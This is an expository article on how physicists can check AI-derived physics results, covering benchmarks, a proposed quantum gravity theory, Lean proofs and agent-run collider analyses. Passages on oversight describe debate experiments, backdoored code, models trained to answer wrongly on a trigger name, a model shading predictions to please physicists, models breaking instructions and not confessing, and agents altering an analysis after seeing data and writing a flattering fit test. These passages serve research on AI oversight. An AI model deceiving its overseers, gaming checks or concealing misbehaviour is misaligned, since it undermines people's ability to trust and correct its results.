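The hand calculation gives (ac + bd)/2, while GPT-5.2 Pro's version is (a + b)(c + d)/4. Their difference is (a − b)(c − d)/4, so they agree unless a differs from b and c differs from d, which can't both happen. If a is +1 and b is −1, then z₂ is above the average and z₃ is higher still, so z₄ has to be below the average, and c and d are both +1. The opposite case works the same way with the signs reversed.

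With n gluons, the formula is a product of n − 2 factors like (a + b)/2. Each factor is 1, −1 or 0, so the amplitude is too. For six gluons, four factors replace 32 terms.

### How the physicists checked it

A pattern that holds up to six gluons could still fail at seven. OpenAI then gave the problem to an internal model, which reached the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The proof starts from a recursion, a rule that builds each amplitude from smaller pieces:

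1. Any piece that combines two or more of the outgoing gluons is zero in this kind of decay. The reason is an inequality about averages, like the one in the four-gluon case.
2. Only one term of the recursion therefore survives.
3. Some algebra turns that term into the formula.

The physicists spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion, which is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. They also tested it against conditions that any such amplitude must meet.

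One of these, called U(1) decoupling, requires the amplitudes for certain orders of the gluons to add up to zero. Here is that test for four gluons with z₂ = 0, z₃ = 3 and z₄ = 1, so z̄ = 4/3. In each row, the signs use the gluons in the order shown.

| Order of the outgoing gluons | a | b | c | d | Amplitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3, 4, 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
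| 4, 2, 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The amplitudes add up to zero, as they should. Someone who has never heard of gluons could run this test.

But the old textbook answer of zero also passes this test, because three zeros add up to zero. The soft theorem is a better test. As one gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude without that gluon, times a known factor. For gluon 4 the factor is (c + d)/2, which the formula contains. Physicists already knew that the remaining three-gluon amplitude could be nonzero, so an answer of zero fails.

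Another condition on the list, cyclicity, is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It requires the answer to stay the same when the labels move around in a circle. The formula covers only decays of gluon 1, and Guevara and colleagues acknowledge that they can satisfy cyclicity trivially by using it to define the formula for the other gluons.

The result has held up so far. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) goes through the standard argument that single-minus amplitudes are zero and notes the half-collinear exception.

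This example is too easy, though, to show how to check an opaque theory. The formula is one line long, physicists followed the whole proof, and they could compare the formula with a trusted recursion. The formula also follows from an accepted theory. If a machine invented the framework as well, physicists would have no independent recursion and might have only checks like decoupling and the soft theorem.

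### Fifty problems and some wrong answer keys

Checking by hand also assumes that the people doing it are more reliable than the machine. For calculations, that may no longer be true.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Most require adapting a known method to a new case, and a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. Every answer is a number or set of numbers that would be hard to guess. Each AI agent worked alone, with no hints, and had one attempt at each problem.

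| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra initially scored nearly 90%. The organizers then gave it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed and asked it to find its mistakes, but it found mistakes in the human solutions instead. The specialists rechecked and corrected their work, and got Astra's answers. The increase in Astra's score from nearly 90% to 98% means that about five of the 50 reference answers were wrong.

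Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and the expert checking it is right 90% of the time, independently. They will disagree on about 12% of problems, and the model will be right in 83% of those disagreements, so a physicist who always sides with the expert when they disagree will usually be wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere audited six existing sets of physics questions. On three of the sets, they reviewed 152 answers that graders had marked wrong, and only four were the model's errors. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal to it. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5% after the audit's corrections. Those two scores cover different numbers of questions,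 but the model scored 82.6% when graded against answers the auditors had derived themselves, before they repaired the wording of any question.

Both results could include wrong answers that were marked correct because the answer key had the same mistake. For most of the question sets, the Yale auditors reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, and Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only problems that Astra had apparently missed. A model and the answer key could share a mistake in TheoPhysEval, because some of the specialists used AI tools to work out their reference answers.

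People can still be useful as checkers if they stop relying on a single derivation. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day. He told Kagan-Kans that it produces comments on almost all of them. He didn't say how many of those comments identify real errors, which anyone who wanted to use Astra as a referee would need to know.

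### A correct calculation is not a correct theory

Someone could perfectly calculate how many photon pairs the particle S would produce at 750 GeV, even though S does not exist. TheoPhysEval measures how well models calculate a number from a theory. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to construct the theory, choose a question worth asking and turn it into a definite calculation. In their experience, current agents are not good at choosing questions, or at switching to an easier and equally interesting problem when the original one is too hard.

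The only problem that none of the agents solved asks them to work backwards from a curve to a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round coefficients. This is a small version of proposing a theory from data. One problem is weak evidence, especially since its solution depends on a play on words in the question. But the agents' 49 successes at working forwards are very little evidence that they can do this kind of task.

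### When only the model can use the theory

Suppose that only the model can apply its theory, perhaps because each step takes a judgement that the model can make but can't write down. Physicists can ask the model what will happen in a given collision, and it gives a number.

Physicists who can't follow a model's theory have to trust the model to apply it correctly, which is a separate skill from finding it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests models on invented worlds with their own laws. It gives separate scores for inferring the law, putting it into usable form and predicting from it, because two models with the same total score can fail at different steps.

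Physicists also have to trust that the number comes from the theory. A model trained on the literature could instead give the Standard Model's value or a guess at the experimental result. Some of the earlier checks still help, because they apply to answers as well as programs. The probabilities should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the number. But a model that always gives the Standard Model's value would pass all of these checks.

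The obvious next step is to use other models as checkers.

### Independent re-derivation and shared errors

The simplest kind of AI checking is to do the calculation twice. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who writes the 4gravitons blog, challenged AI companies to solve some hard problems from his old field. One was to calculate a nine-loop amplitude for six particles in a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. People had reached eight loops in 2023. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude met the challenge within about a month.

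Claude calculated the nine-loop scattering amplitude by two separate routes, which cost $1,000 to $2,000 each. The two answers agreed on all of their more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, according to 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*. Lance Dixon, whose group had done the eight-loop calculation, then independently verified the result.

This is very strong evidence that the answer is right, because two unrelated mistakes would hardly ever give the same 100,000 numbers. But *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026) calls the problem "particularly easy to verify" and says it came with a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. An opaque theory would come with no such recipe. (Von Hippel discloses that Anthropic paid him for his article about the result.)

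Two routes can also share a mistake. If two models each err independently on 5% of problems, both will be wrong on 0.25% of them. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many.

There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. One TheoPhysEval problem requires the areas of certain surfaces, but without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths. With web access, Gemini and GLM both copied formulas for five dimensions into a four-dimensional problem. These models come from different companies, and a majority vote among them could have selected the wrong method. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even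 when the models came from different companies.

Weaker models are also limited as checkers because they may not solve any problem that the stronger model gets wrong. In TheoPhysEval, Astra with web access solved every problem that any other agent solved, so having the others redo its work would never have corrected it.

Copies of one model are likely to share the most errors. In Anthropic's account of Claude's work on the Riemann zeta function, about 60 copies of Claude reviewed one another's work. They also ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function. Those checks are stronger evidence than the reviews because the zeros don't depend on Claude. For a new theory of physics, measurements would have to provide the independent check.

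### Debate

A checker doesn't have to redo the whole calculation if someone points out the step that might be wrong. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate for doing this, in which two models defend different answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides which one wins. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

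Suppose a derivation has a million lines, and the debaters disagree about the result. The judge asks each of them what line 500,000 contains. If they agree, the dispute must be in the second half, and if they don't, it must be in the first. With twenty such questions, the judge can narrow the dispute to a single line and check only that one.

This would work well if the theory's only problem were its length. But if the disputed line uses a concept that no human can grasp, a human judge still can't evaluate it. Debate can also fail on long arguments that don't divide so neatly. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which an argument had so many parts that the honest side knew the argument was wrong somewhere but couldn't say where.

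Experiments have given mixed results:

- In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.
- In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried tasks where the judge could see everything but was a weaker model. Debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.
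- In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one. They set the gap at 400 Elo points, which in chess means that the stronger player scores about 91%. The weaker model succeeded in 51.7% of debates, but in only 10% of attempts to find a backdoor hidden in code.

The results with stories hidden from the judge are the most encouraging but the least relevant here, because debaters could quote the story to prove a point. With an opaque theory, the judge can see all the equations but cannot follow them, which is closer to what Kenton and colleagues tested.

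Debate also needs debaters that compete rather than collude. Fleming and colleagues list cheating and unintended collusion between agents among the problems researchers have already seen. They want particle theorists to build shared tests of which models are reliable for which tasks.

### Arguments that a weaker checker can follow

Researchers can also train the proposer to write more clearly, instead of giving the judge more help. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on grade-school mathematics. They trained a strong model to play two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that a small model accepted and in the other for wrong solutions that fooled the small model. Meanwhile, the small model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

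As training went on, people with limited time also got better at judging the solutions written to be helpful. Training a model only to be correct made its solutions harder for people to check. However, the model trained to be clear gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be correct.

If the same trade-off holds in physics, a laboratory that wants the most accurate theory will tend to get one that is harder to check than necessary. Some theories might then be opaque only because nobody rewarded the model for explaining them. It would make sense to try this kind of training before concluding that a theory is beyond human comprehension, although it can't help if no clear argument exists.

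### Getting a model to report what it knows

A model may have information that it doesn't put into its answers. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. In physics, a model might predict that a proposed experiment will find a signal, even though its internal calculation implies that the experiment will find nothing, because people have rewarded it for answers they find convincing. Researchers would like to train it to report what it calculated. But on every question where people can check the answer, a model that does this gets the same reward as one that reports what a well-informed physicist would believe. Their answers differ only where people can't check, which is the case that matters for an opaque theory.

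One approach is to read the answer from the network's internal activity with a probe, as Internò and colleagues did for planetary forces. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The researchers had ensured that these models contained the correct answers, which nobody can do for an unknown law of nature.

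Another approach is to ask the model whether it misbehaved. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported training a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after each answer, and rewarding the confession only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Confessions might expose a model that knowingly adjusted a prediction to please physicists, but they wouldn't reveal an honest mistake.

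Physicists can measure how well any of these checkers works by planting errors in correct derivations. They could change a sign or drop a factor of two in some of them, then count how many errors the checker finds and how many it reports where there are none. The faulty human solutions from TheoPhysEval would be a better test, since specialists made those mistakes naturally and didn't notice them. The catch rate would apply only to mistakes that people can recognise once someone points them out.

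## A proposed theory of quantum gravity that experiments cannot yet test

On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, published a theory of quantum gravity in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The theory starts from general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) and the requirement that the mathematics be consistent, and was not inferred from data. Physicists had to judge it even though no experiment could test it.

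The Planck scale is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. LHC collisions reach 13,600 GeV, so a collider would need roughly 10¹⁵ times as much energy to study quantum effects of gravity directly. If it used the LHC's magnets, its radius would have to be larger by the same factor, about 400 light years instead of 4.3 kilometres.

### What it means to quantise gravity

In general relativity, gravity is the shape of space and time. The theory's main field, the metric, sets the distance between neighbouring points. Physicists quantise a theory by replacing its quantities with operators. These act on a state, which gives the probability of each measurement result. In a quantum theory of gravity, the area of a surface would have a range of possible values with different probabilities, as an electron's position does.

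General relativity doesn't determine how to turn its classical quantities into quantum operators, because the order of operators matters. For position x and momentum p, xp − px = iħ. The classical quantity xp could therefore become the operator xp, px or the average of the two. These choices agree when ħ is negligible, but can lead to different quantum theories.

The usual approach to quantum gravity also produces infinities. It treats gravity as small ripples, called gravitons, on a fixed background, and expands every answer in powers of Newton's constant G. In empty space, the theory's existing parameters can't absorb the infinities that appear at two loops. Removing the infinities at every order would require infinitely many new parameters, and physicists would have to measure each one.

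### Light cones and a gravitational clock

A light cone, or null cone, consists of all the light rays that leave or reach one event. Chandrasekaran studies a causal diamond, the region enclosed by the cone that spreads out from one event and the cone that closes in on a later one. The two cones meet at a closed surface called the corner.

Einstein's equations include constraints, which limit the shapes that space can have at a given moment. On a light cone, the constraints become ordinary differential equations along each ray, and Chandrasekaran solves them before quantising. The only things left to quantise are the gravitational waves that cross the cone and a few quantities at the corner, such as its area.

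To select a region of limited size, Chandrasekaran uses a "gravitational clock", which measures roughly how far along the rays the corner lies. For a round corner of radius R, the reading along one ray is

R × ∫ e^Ξ(v) dv, with v running from ε to 1

Here v marks the position along the ray and equals 1 at the corner, and ε is a small starting value. Ξ adds up the square of the shear, the distortion that gravitational waves cause in a bundle of rays. Without waves, Ξ is zero and the clock reads (1 − ε)R. If Ξ were 0.1 all along the ray, the reading would be 10.5% higher. Because Ξ can't be negative, if the reading is at most ℓ, the corner's area is at most 4πℓ²/(1 − ε)².

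### What Chandrasekaran claims

The main claims are a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, finite amplitudes and a calculation of black-hole entropy.

The finite amplitudes come from focusing. Short waves produce a lot of shear, which makes Ξ large, and a factor of e^−Ξ then suppresses their contribution. This works only if the physicist keeps G fixed while including shorter and shorter waves. A simple function behaves in the same way. For any fixed positive g, e^(−gN²) shrinks to zero as N grows. But expanding it in powers of g gives

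1 − gN² + ½g²N⁴ − …

and every term after the first grows without limit. In Chandrasekaran's calculation, the two-loop term also grows as N², where N measures how many short waves it includes, while the full answer stays finite.

This result covers overlaps between particular quantum states. An obvious next step is to calculate the amplitude for two gravitons to collide and scatter. Chandrasekaran calls this calculation an important test and leaves it for future work.

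Black-hole entropy is a standard test because Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out in the 1970s what it should be. In units where the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant are 1, the entropy is the area of the horizon divided by 4Għ. Chandrasekaran obtains this term and a small correction. For a black hole of given mass, the correction is 106/45 times the logarithm of the main term, which agrees with an earlier result by Ashoke Sen. However, both calculations use the same curvature term, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

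Nobody could measure the correction, which is about 420 for a black hole with the mass of the Sun, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for the main term. Loop quantum gravity, a rival approach, gives a coefficient of −3/2 in a somewhat different setting (a non-rotating horizon of fixed area).

Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop "several of the calculations and proofs", over about 400 million tokens of back-and-forth. That is around 600,000 pages, though such totals often count the same material many times. Chandrasekaran doesn't identify these calculations in the acknowledgements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the theory came from the model. Specialists could still follow the theory well enough to publish detailed objections within a week.

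### Oppenheim's three tests

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim published a response, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), a day after the paper appeared. He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but concludes that the paper doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim works on a rival theory, so he has both expertise and an interest in the outcome.

He objects in general that quantising a classical theory does physics backwards, because nature is quantum to begin with and classical physics should emerge from it. He accepts that the classical part of the paper, which solves the constraints along light rays, looks sound. But physicists can solve the constraints in more than one way before quantising, and he expects the resulting quantum theories to differ. They might also differ from a theory that is quantised first and constrained afterwards. Chandrasekaran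 lists both questions as open, but has shown that the two orders agree for one simple constraint at the corner.

Oppenheim proposes three quick checks for any theory of quantum gravity, and argues that this one fails all of them.

**Does it give the right black-hole entropy by counting states?** If a black hole has W possible internal states, all equally likely, its entropy is ln W. String theorists have done this count for some idealised black holes. Chandrasekaran instead uses an older method, which involves continuing a change of speed to imaginary values. It gives each state a weight of e^−s, where s is its horizon area divided by 4Għ. If Z is the sum of all the weights, a state's probability is e^−s/Z, and the standard formula for entropy becomes

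S = (average of s) + ln Z

The average of s is already the Bekenstein–Hawking term, so the right answer follows as long as Z is finite and ln Z is small. Chandrasekaran then infers from Z roughly how many states there must be. Oppenheim objects that this inference doesn't count the states, and that the proof that there are finitely many assumes Z is finite, which itself has to be proved.

General relativity has a symmetry called diffeomorphism invariance, which means that its predictions don't depend on how physicists label the points of space and time. According to Oppenheim, Chandrasekaran imposes this symmetry on the proposed theory as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies all the axioms together.

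**Does it reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible?** Chandrasekaran derives Einstein's equations for states that closely resemble a single classical spacetime. The derivation uses a Hamiltonian, the operator that moves a state forward in time, but Oppenheim says the paper never constructs one. This matters because a rule for turning a classical expression into an operator doesn't guarantee that the operator is well defined.

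These tests are demanding. Oppenheim says that even for loop quantum gravity, the best-developed theory of this type, the classical limit has long been the main open problem. The tests are also only minimum requirements, because several different theories could pass all three. Oppenheim wants researchers to agree on such criteria now because he expects many more papers like this one. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports a German physicist's count showing that papers on unified theories increased more than 300-fold in two years on one open repository.

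### Claude's list of 21 obstacles

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude models to list the known obstacles to this kind of quantisation, then check what the paper does about each.

| What the paper does, according to the Claude models | Obstacles |
| --- | --- |
| Solves it | 1 |
| Sidesteps it | 7 |
| Assumes it away | 6 |
| Doesn't mention it | 7 |

The solved obstacle is minor and can be solved with a standard trick. Oppenheim says he knows the subject well enough to be confident that Chandrasekaran hasn't established the main claims, but he did not check every detail of the models' work, and he published it so that others could.

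Sidestepping a problem can be legitimate, so this result shouldn't be read as a score of 1 out of 21. For example, one of the constraints requires the Hamiltonian to turn the quantum state into zero, so nothing ever changes. Physicists call this the problem of time. A physicist who solves the constraints before quantising doesn't face it in that form, though a different difficulty may take its place. The six obstacles that the paper assumes away are more worrying. The Claude models also wrote the list that they used for grading, so an error in their understanding of the field could affect both the list and the grading.

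### Do the states exist, and are there finitely many?

A more technical criticism, Christopher Mogni's *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026), appeared on 1 December. The entropy calculation depends on the claim that limiting the clock's reading leaves a finite, nonzero number of independent quantum states. Mogni argues that Chandrasekaran has not established that the number is finite or that it is nonzero.

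The clock might leave no states. Ξ is a sum of squares of the shear, and in quantum theory the shear at nearby points obeys an uncertainty relation, as position and momentum do, so the squares can't all be zero. As physicists describe the ray in finer detail, they include more pairs of quantities that obey such a relation, and the smallest possible value of Ξ keeps rising, along with the clock's lowest reading. In the limit of perfect detail, the lowest reading is infinite, so no state has a reading below any finite cutoff.

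Chandrasekaran's estimates support the opposite conclusion, but Mogni notes that they hold the level of detail fixed. He illustrates the danger with the fraction N/(L + N), whose limit depends on whether N or L is made large first. Here N is the level of detail, and L is a cut-off that should eventually be very large. If N is 1,000 and L is a million, the fraction is about 0.001, and it approaches zero as L grows. But if N first grows to a trillion while L is still a million, the fraction is 0.999999.

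Mogni's proof that the states disappear applies only to a simplified theory, with weak waves on a round background. In the full theory, other effects might cancel the rise in Ξ. He conjectures that they don't, and says that a single state with finite Ξ would prove him wrong. Chandrasekaran, by contrast, says there is "strong evidence" for such states, but writes that a fully rigorous proof "remains to be done".

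Suppose the states do exist. Chandrasekaran's argument that their number is finite goes roughly like this:

1. Assume there are infinitely many states. The clock limits the corner's area, so infinitely many of them must have almost the same area.
2. A boost, which changes the relative speed of the two sides of the corner, acts in almost the same way on all of those states. It therefore hardly affects the correlation between gravitational waves on the two sides.
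3. In a smooth spacetime, a boost does affect it. A boost to 76% of the speed of light weakens the correlation by about 21%.
4. This is a contradiction, so there are finitely many states.

The contradiction holds only if the sum over states gives the same finite answer as the smooth spacetime. Mogni makes Oppenheim's charge of circularity precise by showing that this condition already implies the conclusion. Every state contributes a weight between some positive number c and 1, so d states have a total weight between cd and d. If the total is finite, d must be finite, and steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary. If d is infinite, the total is infinite, so there is no finite answer to compare with the smooth spacetime's.

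Mogni also gives a counterexample, a modified clock that does not depend on fine detail in how the shear varies from one ray to the next. This clock limits the area in the same way but allows infinitely many states with the same area, the same clock probabilities and the same response to a boost. He suggests that a separate calculation in Chandrasekaran's appendix might supply the missing condition if someone could extend it to all the states.

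Physicists often subtract unwanted minimum values. Here the subtraction could make Ξ negative, in which case the clock would no longer limit the area. Mogni shows that, under some standard assumptions, a simplified clock of this kind allows infinitely many states just above its minimum reading, though the exact clock could behave differently.

The claims of a discrete set of possible areas and a finite Z, and therefore the entropy calculation, currently rest on an unproved assumption, though this doesn't prove that the theory is wrong. Mogni found the gap with pencil-and-paper mathematics, so physicists can criticise a theory of quantum gravity without experiments, even though they can't confirm one.

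### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians now settle many disputes about AI-written proofs with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing comparable. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from stated axioms and definitions, but it can't confirm that the axioms are true of nature. For example, a computer could check Newton's proof that a single planet follows an ellipse around its star, but Mercury's orbit would still differ from the one his theory predicts.

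Lean could help with parts of the dispute over Chandrasekaran's paper. Mogni's inequality between cd and d would be easy to check. But before anyone could check the theorem about finitely many states, someone would have to do the difficult work of defining the clock exactly, including what happens in the limit of perfect detail. Trying to write the argument in Lean would probably show that this definition is missing without supplying one.

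A formal proof is also worthless if the axioms contradict one another, because every statement follows from a contradiction. From inconsistent axioms, Lean would accept a proof that a causal diamond has finitely many states and another that it has infinitely many. Oppenheim therefore asks for evidence that some theory satisfies Chandrasekaran's axioms, which is the kind of question mathematicians call an existence problem.

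### Yang–Mills theory and the lattice

The best-known existence problem in physics concerns Yang–Mills theory, the framework for the strong and weak forces. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but its calculations produce infinities at short distances, and the techniques for removing them don't prove that a consistent theory exists. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for proving that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero even though gluons have none.

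In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks, exists in four-dimensional spacetime. According to Huxiu, OpenAI initially withheld the 1,147-page written proof and asked a committee led by a Nobel laureate to vouch for the result. On 10 November the committee released the Lean code, which had passed a computer check. Its members said that they had needed AI to make sense of the code and did not fully understand the proof. The written proof followed on 25 November.

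The proof is therefore close to an opaque argument that people can still trust. Lean has checked the steps, so people don't have to follow all 1,147 pages, but they do have to understand the final statement. Critics say that the official prize problem excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI's model proved, so OpenAI exaggerated in calling it half of the problem. Lean can't settle this, but mathematicians can compare the proved statement with the official one.

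The lattice definition of the Standard Model that Nathaniel Craig put forward in October 2026 concerns another problem with a clear mathematical criterion. The weak force makes it difficult to put the whole Standard Model on a grid like the one that physicists use to calculate the proton's mass. On a grid with spacing a, the simplest replacement for a particle's momentum k is

sin(ka) / a

For small k this is nearly equal to k, but it returns to zero at k = π/a, where it describes an unwanted second particle. In four dimensions there are 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one, half left-handed and half right-handed. A standard fix can remove the extra particles for the strong force, which treats both kinds alike. But the same fix breaks the symmetry of the weak force, which acts only on left-handed matter particles.

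A successful lattice definition has to preserve the symmetry, contain only the wanted particles and approach the known theory as the spacing shrinks. Physicists can check all of this with proofs and computer calculations, without any new measurement.

Some questions about quantum gravity are equally well defined. On 17 November Anthropic announced that Claude had answered two of them, both about simplified universes. Hawking and Don Page found in 1983 that a universe of hot gas can suddenly turn into one containing a black hole, much as water boils. Physicists can study the same change in a related quantum theory without gravity, but nobody had finished the calculation that would show whether the change is abrupt there too. Several copies of Claude calculated each step independently and found that it is abrupt. Claude also worked out an upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in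 a universe with two dimensions of space, and proved that the limit can't be any lower. Lean checked that proof. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

Huxiu quotes Daniel Harlow, a physicist who studies quantum gravity at MIT, as saying that nobody can provide a Lean certificate showing that a theory is the right one. He says most of his work is deciding what to calculate, and he may be 95% finished by the time he can start calculating. Physicists reacted calmly to the Yang–Mills proof because accelerators had confirmed the theory decades before anyone proved that it exists mathematically. Chandrasekaran's theory would have no such experimental support, even if someone proved that it exists.

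## Testing an opaque theory by experiment

If a theory's effects show up at energies that colliders can reach, physicists can test it without following its reasoning. They need numbers from the theory, and rules that stop anyone from adjusting those numbers or the analysis after seeing the data. A test could work like this:

1. The proposer hands over the theory, the program that calculates its predictions, and a list of predicted measurements with uncertainties. An outside body publishes all of this with a date. If only the model can use the theory, the model supplies the numbers, and outsiders ask for each one several times to check that the answers agree.
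2. Other physicists publish the Standard Model's predictions for the same measurements, and drop any measurement for which the two predictions are too close to tell apart.
3. Everyone agrees in writing which results would count as a pass and which as a failure.
4. The experiment collects new data, or uses old data that nobody has analysed in this way.
5. The experimenters blind the analysis, which means that they settle every selection cut and uncertainty before looking at the part of the data where the signal should be.
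6. A second experiment repeats the measurement with its own detector and software.

Albert's search for the top quark was not a test of this kind, because physicists had already found the top quark and measured its mass.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model proposes a theory that nobody can follow, along with a program that calculates its predictions. According to the program, the LHC should produce extra photon pairs with masses near 920 GeV, and a smaller number near 1,310 GeV. Existing data contain 30 pairs near 920 GeV, where the Standard Model predicts 20. The language model may have built its theory to fit this 2-sigma excess, so those 30 pairs can't count as evidence for the theory.

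The experiment then collects five times as much data. For the region near 920 GeV, the Standard Model now predicts 100 pairs and the opaque theory predicts 180. A count of 155 or more would be at least 5 sigma above the Standard Model's prediction. If the theory is right, the count should fall between 155 and 207 about 95% of the time, so the physicists choose that range as a pass. Here are some possible results:

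| Measurement | Standard Model | Opaque theory | Count | Distance from Standard Model | Distance from theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, near 920 GeV | 100 | 180 | 171 | 6.4 sigma | 0.7 sigma |
| First experiment, near 1,310 GeV | 25 | 55 | 52 | 4.7 sigma | 0.4 sigma |
| Second experiment, near 920 GeV | 80 | 144 | 139 | 6.0 sigma | 0.4 sigma |

The theory passes. To see how strong the evidence is, compare the probability of getting exactly 171 pairs under each theory:

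(180/100)¹⁷¹ × e⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁸

The count is about 800 million times more probable under the opaque theory than under the Standard Model. But an ordinary new particle that produced 80 extra pairs would explain it equally well. The smaller peak, near 1,310 GeV, helps distinguish these two explanations. A theory with only one new particle predicts 25 pairs there, and a count of 52 is about 60,000 times more probable under the opaque theory than under that one. Someone could still write an ordinary theory with two new particles, but only by choosing the second mass after seeing the data.

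If the first count had been 112, the theory would have failed by 5 sigma. The model could then produce a corrected version, but physicists would have to treat it as a new theory and test it on new data.

The example also assumes that the Standard Model's prediction is exact. If it were uncertain by 10%, a count of 155 would be only 55/√(100 + 10²) = 3.9 sigma above it, and a count of 171 would barely reach 5 sigma. Physicists therefore need to understand the detector and the background very well, even if they don't understand the theory.

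### Analyses run by agents

A collider analysis typically takes a graduate student or postdoc years. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* that AI agents can do one in about ten hours. Their framework, Just Furnish Context (JFC), gives Claude Opus 4.8 a short request, such as measuring the properties of the Z boson, and written guidance on how physicists do such work. The agents choose the cuts, estimate the background and uncertainties, and write a report. Other agents review each stage.

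JFC blinds its analyses in three stages. The agents first work only with simulated data in the region where the signal should be. Next, they look at a random 10% of the real data there to check for serious errors. The program then stops until a person approves the full analysis, asks for changes or ends the project. In the example above, the 10% sample would contain about 10 photon pairs under the Standard Model and 18 under the opaque theory, which is enough to expose a serious bug but not to decide between the two theories.

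Moreno and colleagues ran JFC on public data from ALEPH, one of the LEP experiments, and from CMS. They compared nine results with published values, and eight agreed within 2 sigma. The ninth, the width of the Z boson's mass peak, was 3.4 sigma too low because the agents hadn't fully corrected for events lost at energies away from the peak.

Some of the agreement is weak evidence, because a result with a large uncertainty is compatible with a wide range of values. The agents measured how often the Higgs boson decays to tau particles, on a scale where 1 is the Standard Model's prediction and 0 means no signal. They got 1.20 ± 1.13, which agrees with CMS's published 1.01 ± 0.41 but is also only about one sigma from zero. The published values were also already available, so these analyses did not test the agents on unknown answers.

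The Higgs result also shows how blinding can fail. When the agents first looked at the full data, they got 0.34 ± 1.20. They then replaced a rough assumption about the background with a measurement they had already made but not used, which raised the result to 1.20. The new analysis is probably better, but the agents made the change after seeing the first result, and it brought the result closer to the expected value. In a test of an opaque theory, physicists should publish both numbers and treat the changed analysis as provisional until new data confirm it.

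In the same analysis, the agents wrote a faulty test of how well their statistical model fitted the data, and it gave every fit a nearly perfect score. They later replaced it with the standard test, which the main fit passed only narrowly. Such a test is dangerous because it makes a bad analysis look unusually good.

### From a theory to an expected count

Someone also has to calculate how many events would pass the experimenters' cuts if the theory were true. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this step. Each agent received a CMS paper and the standard simulation programs, and had to reproduce the number of events that a known theory would give in each part of a histogram, without seeing the reference values. The ten tasks came from four CMS searches, and each run was limited to two and a half hours.

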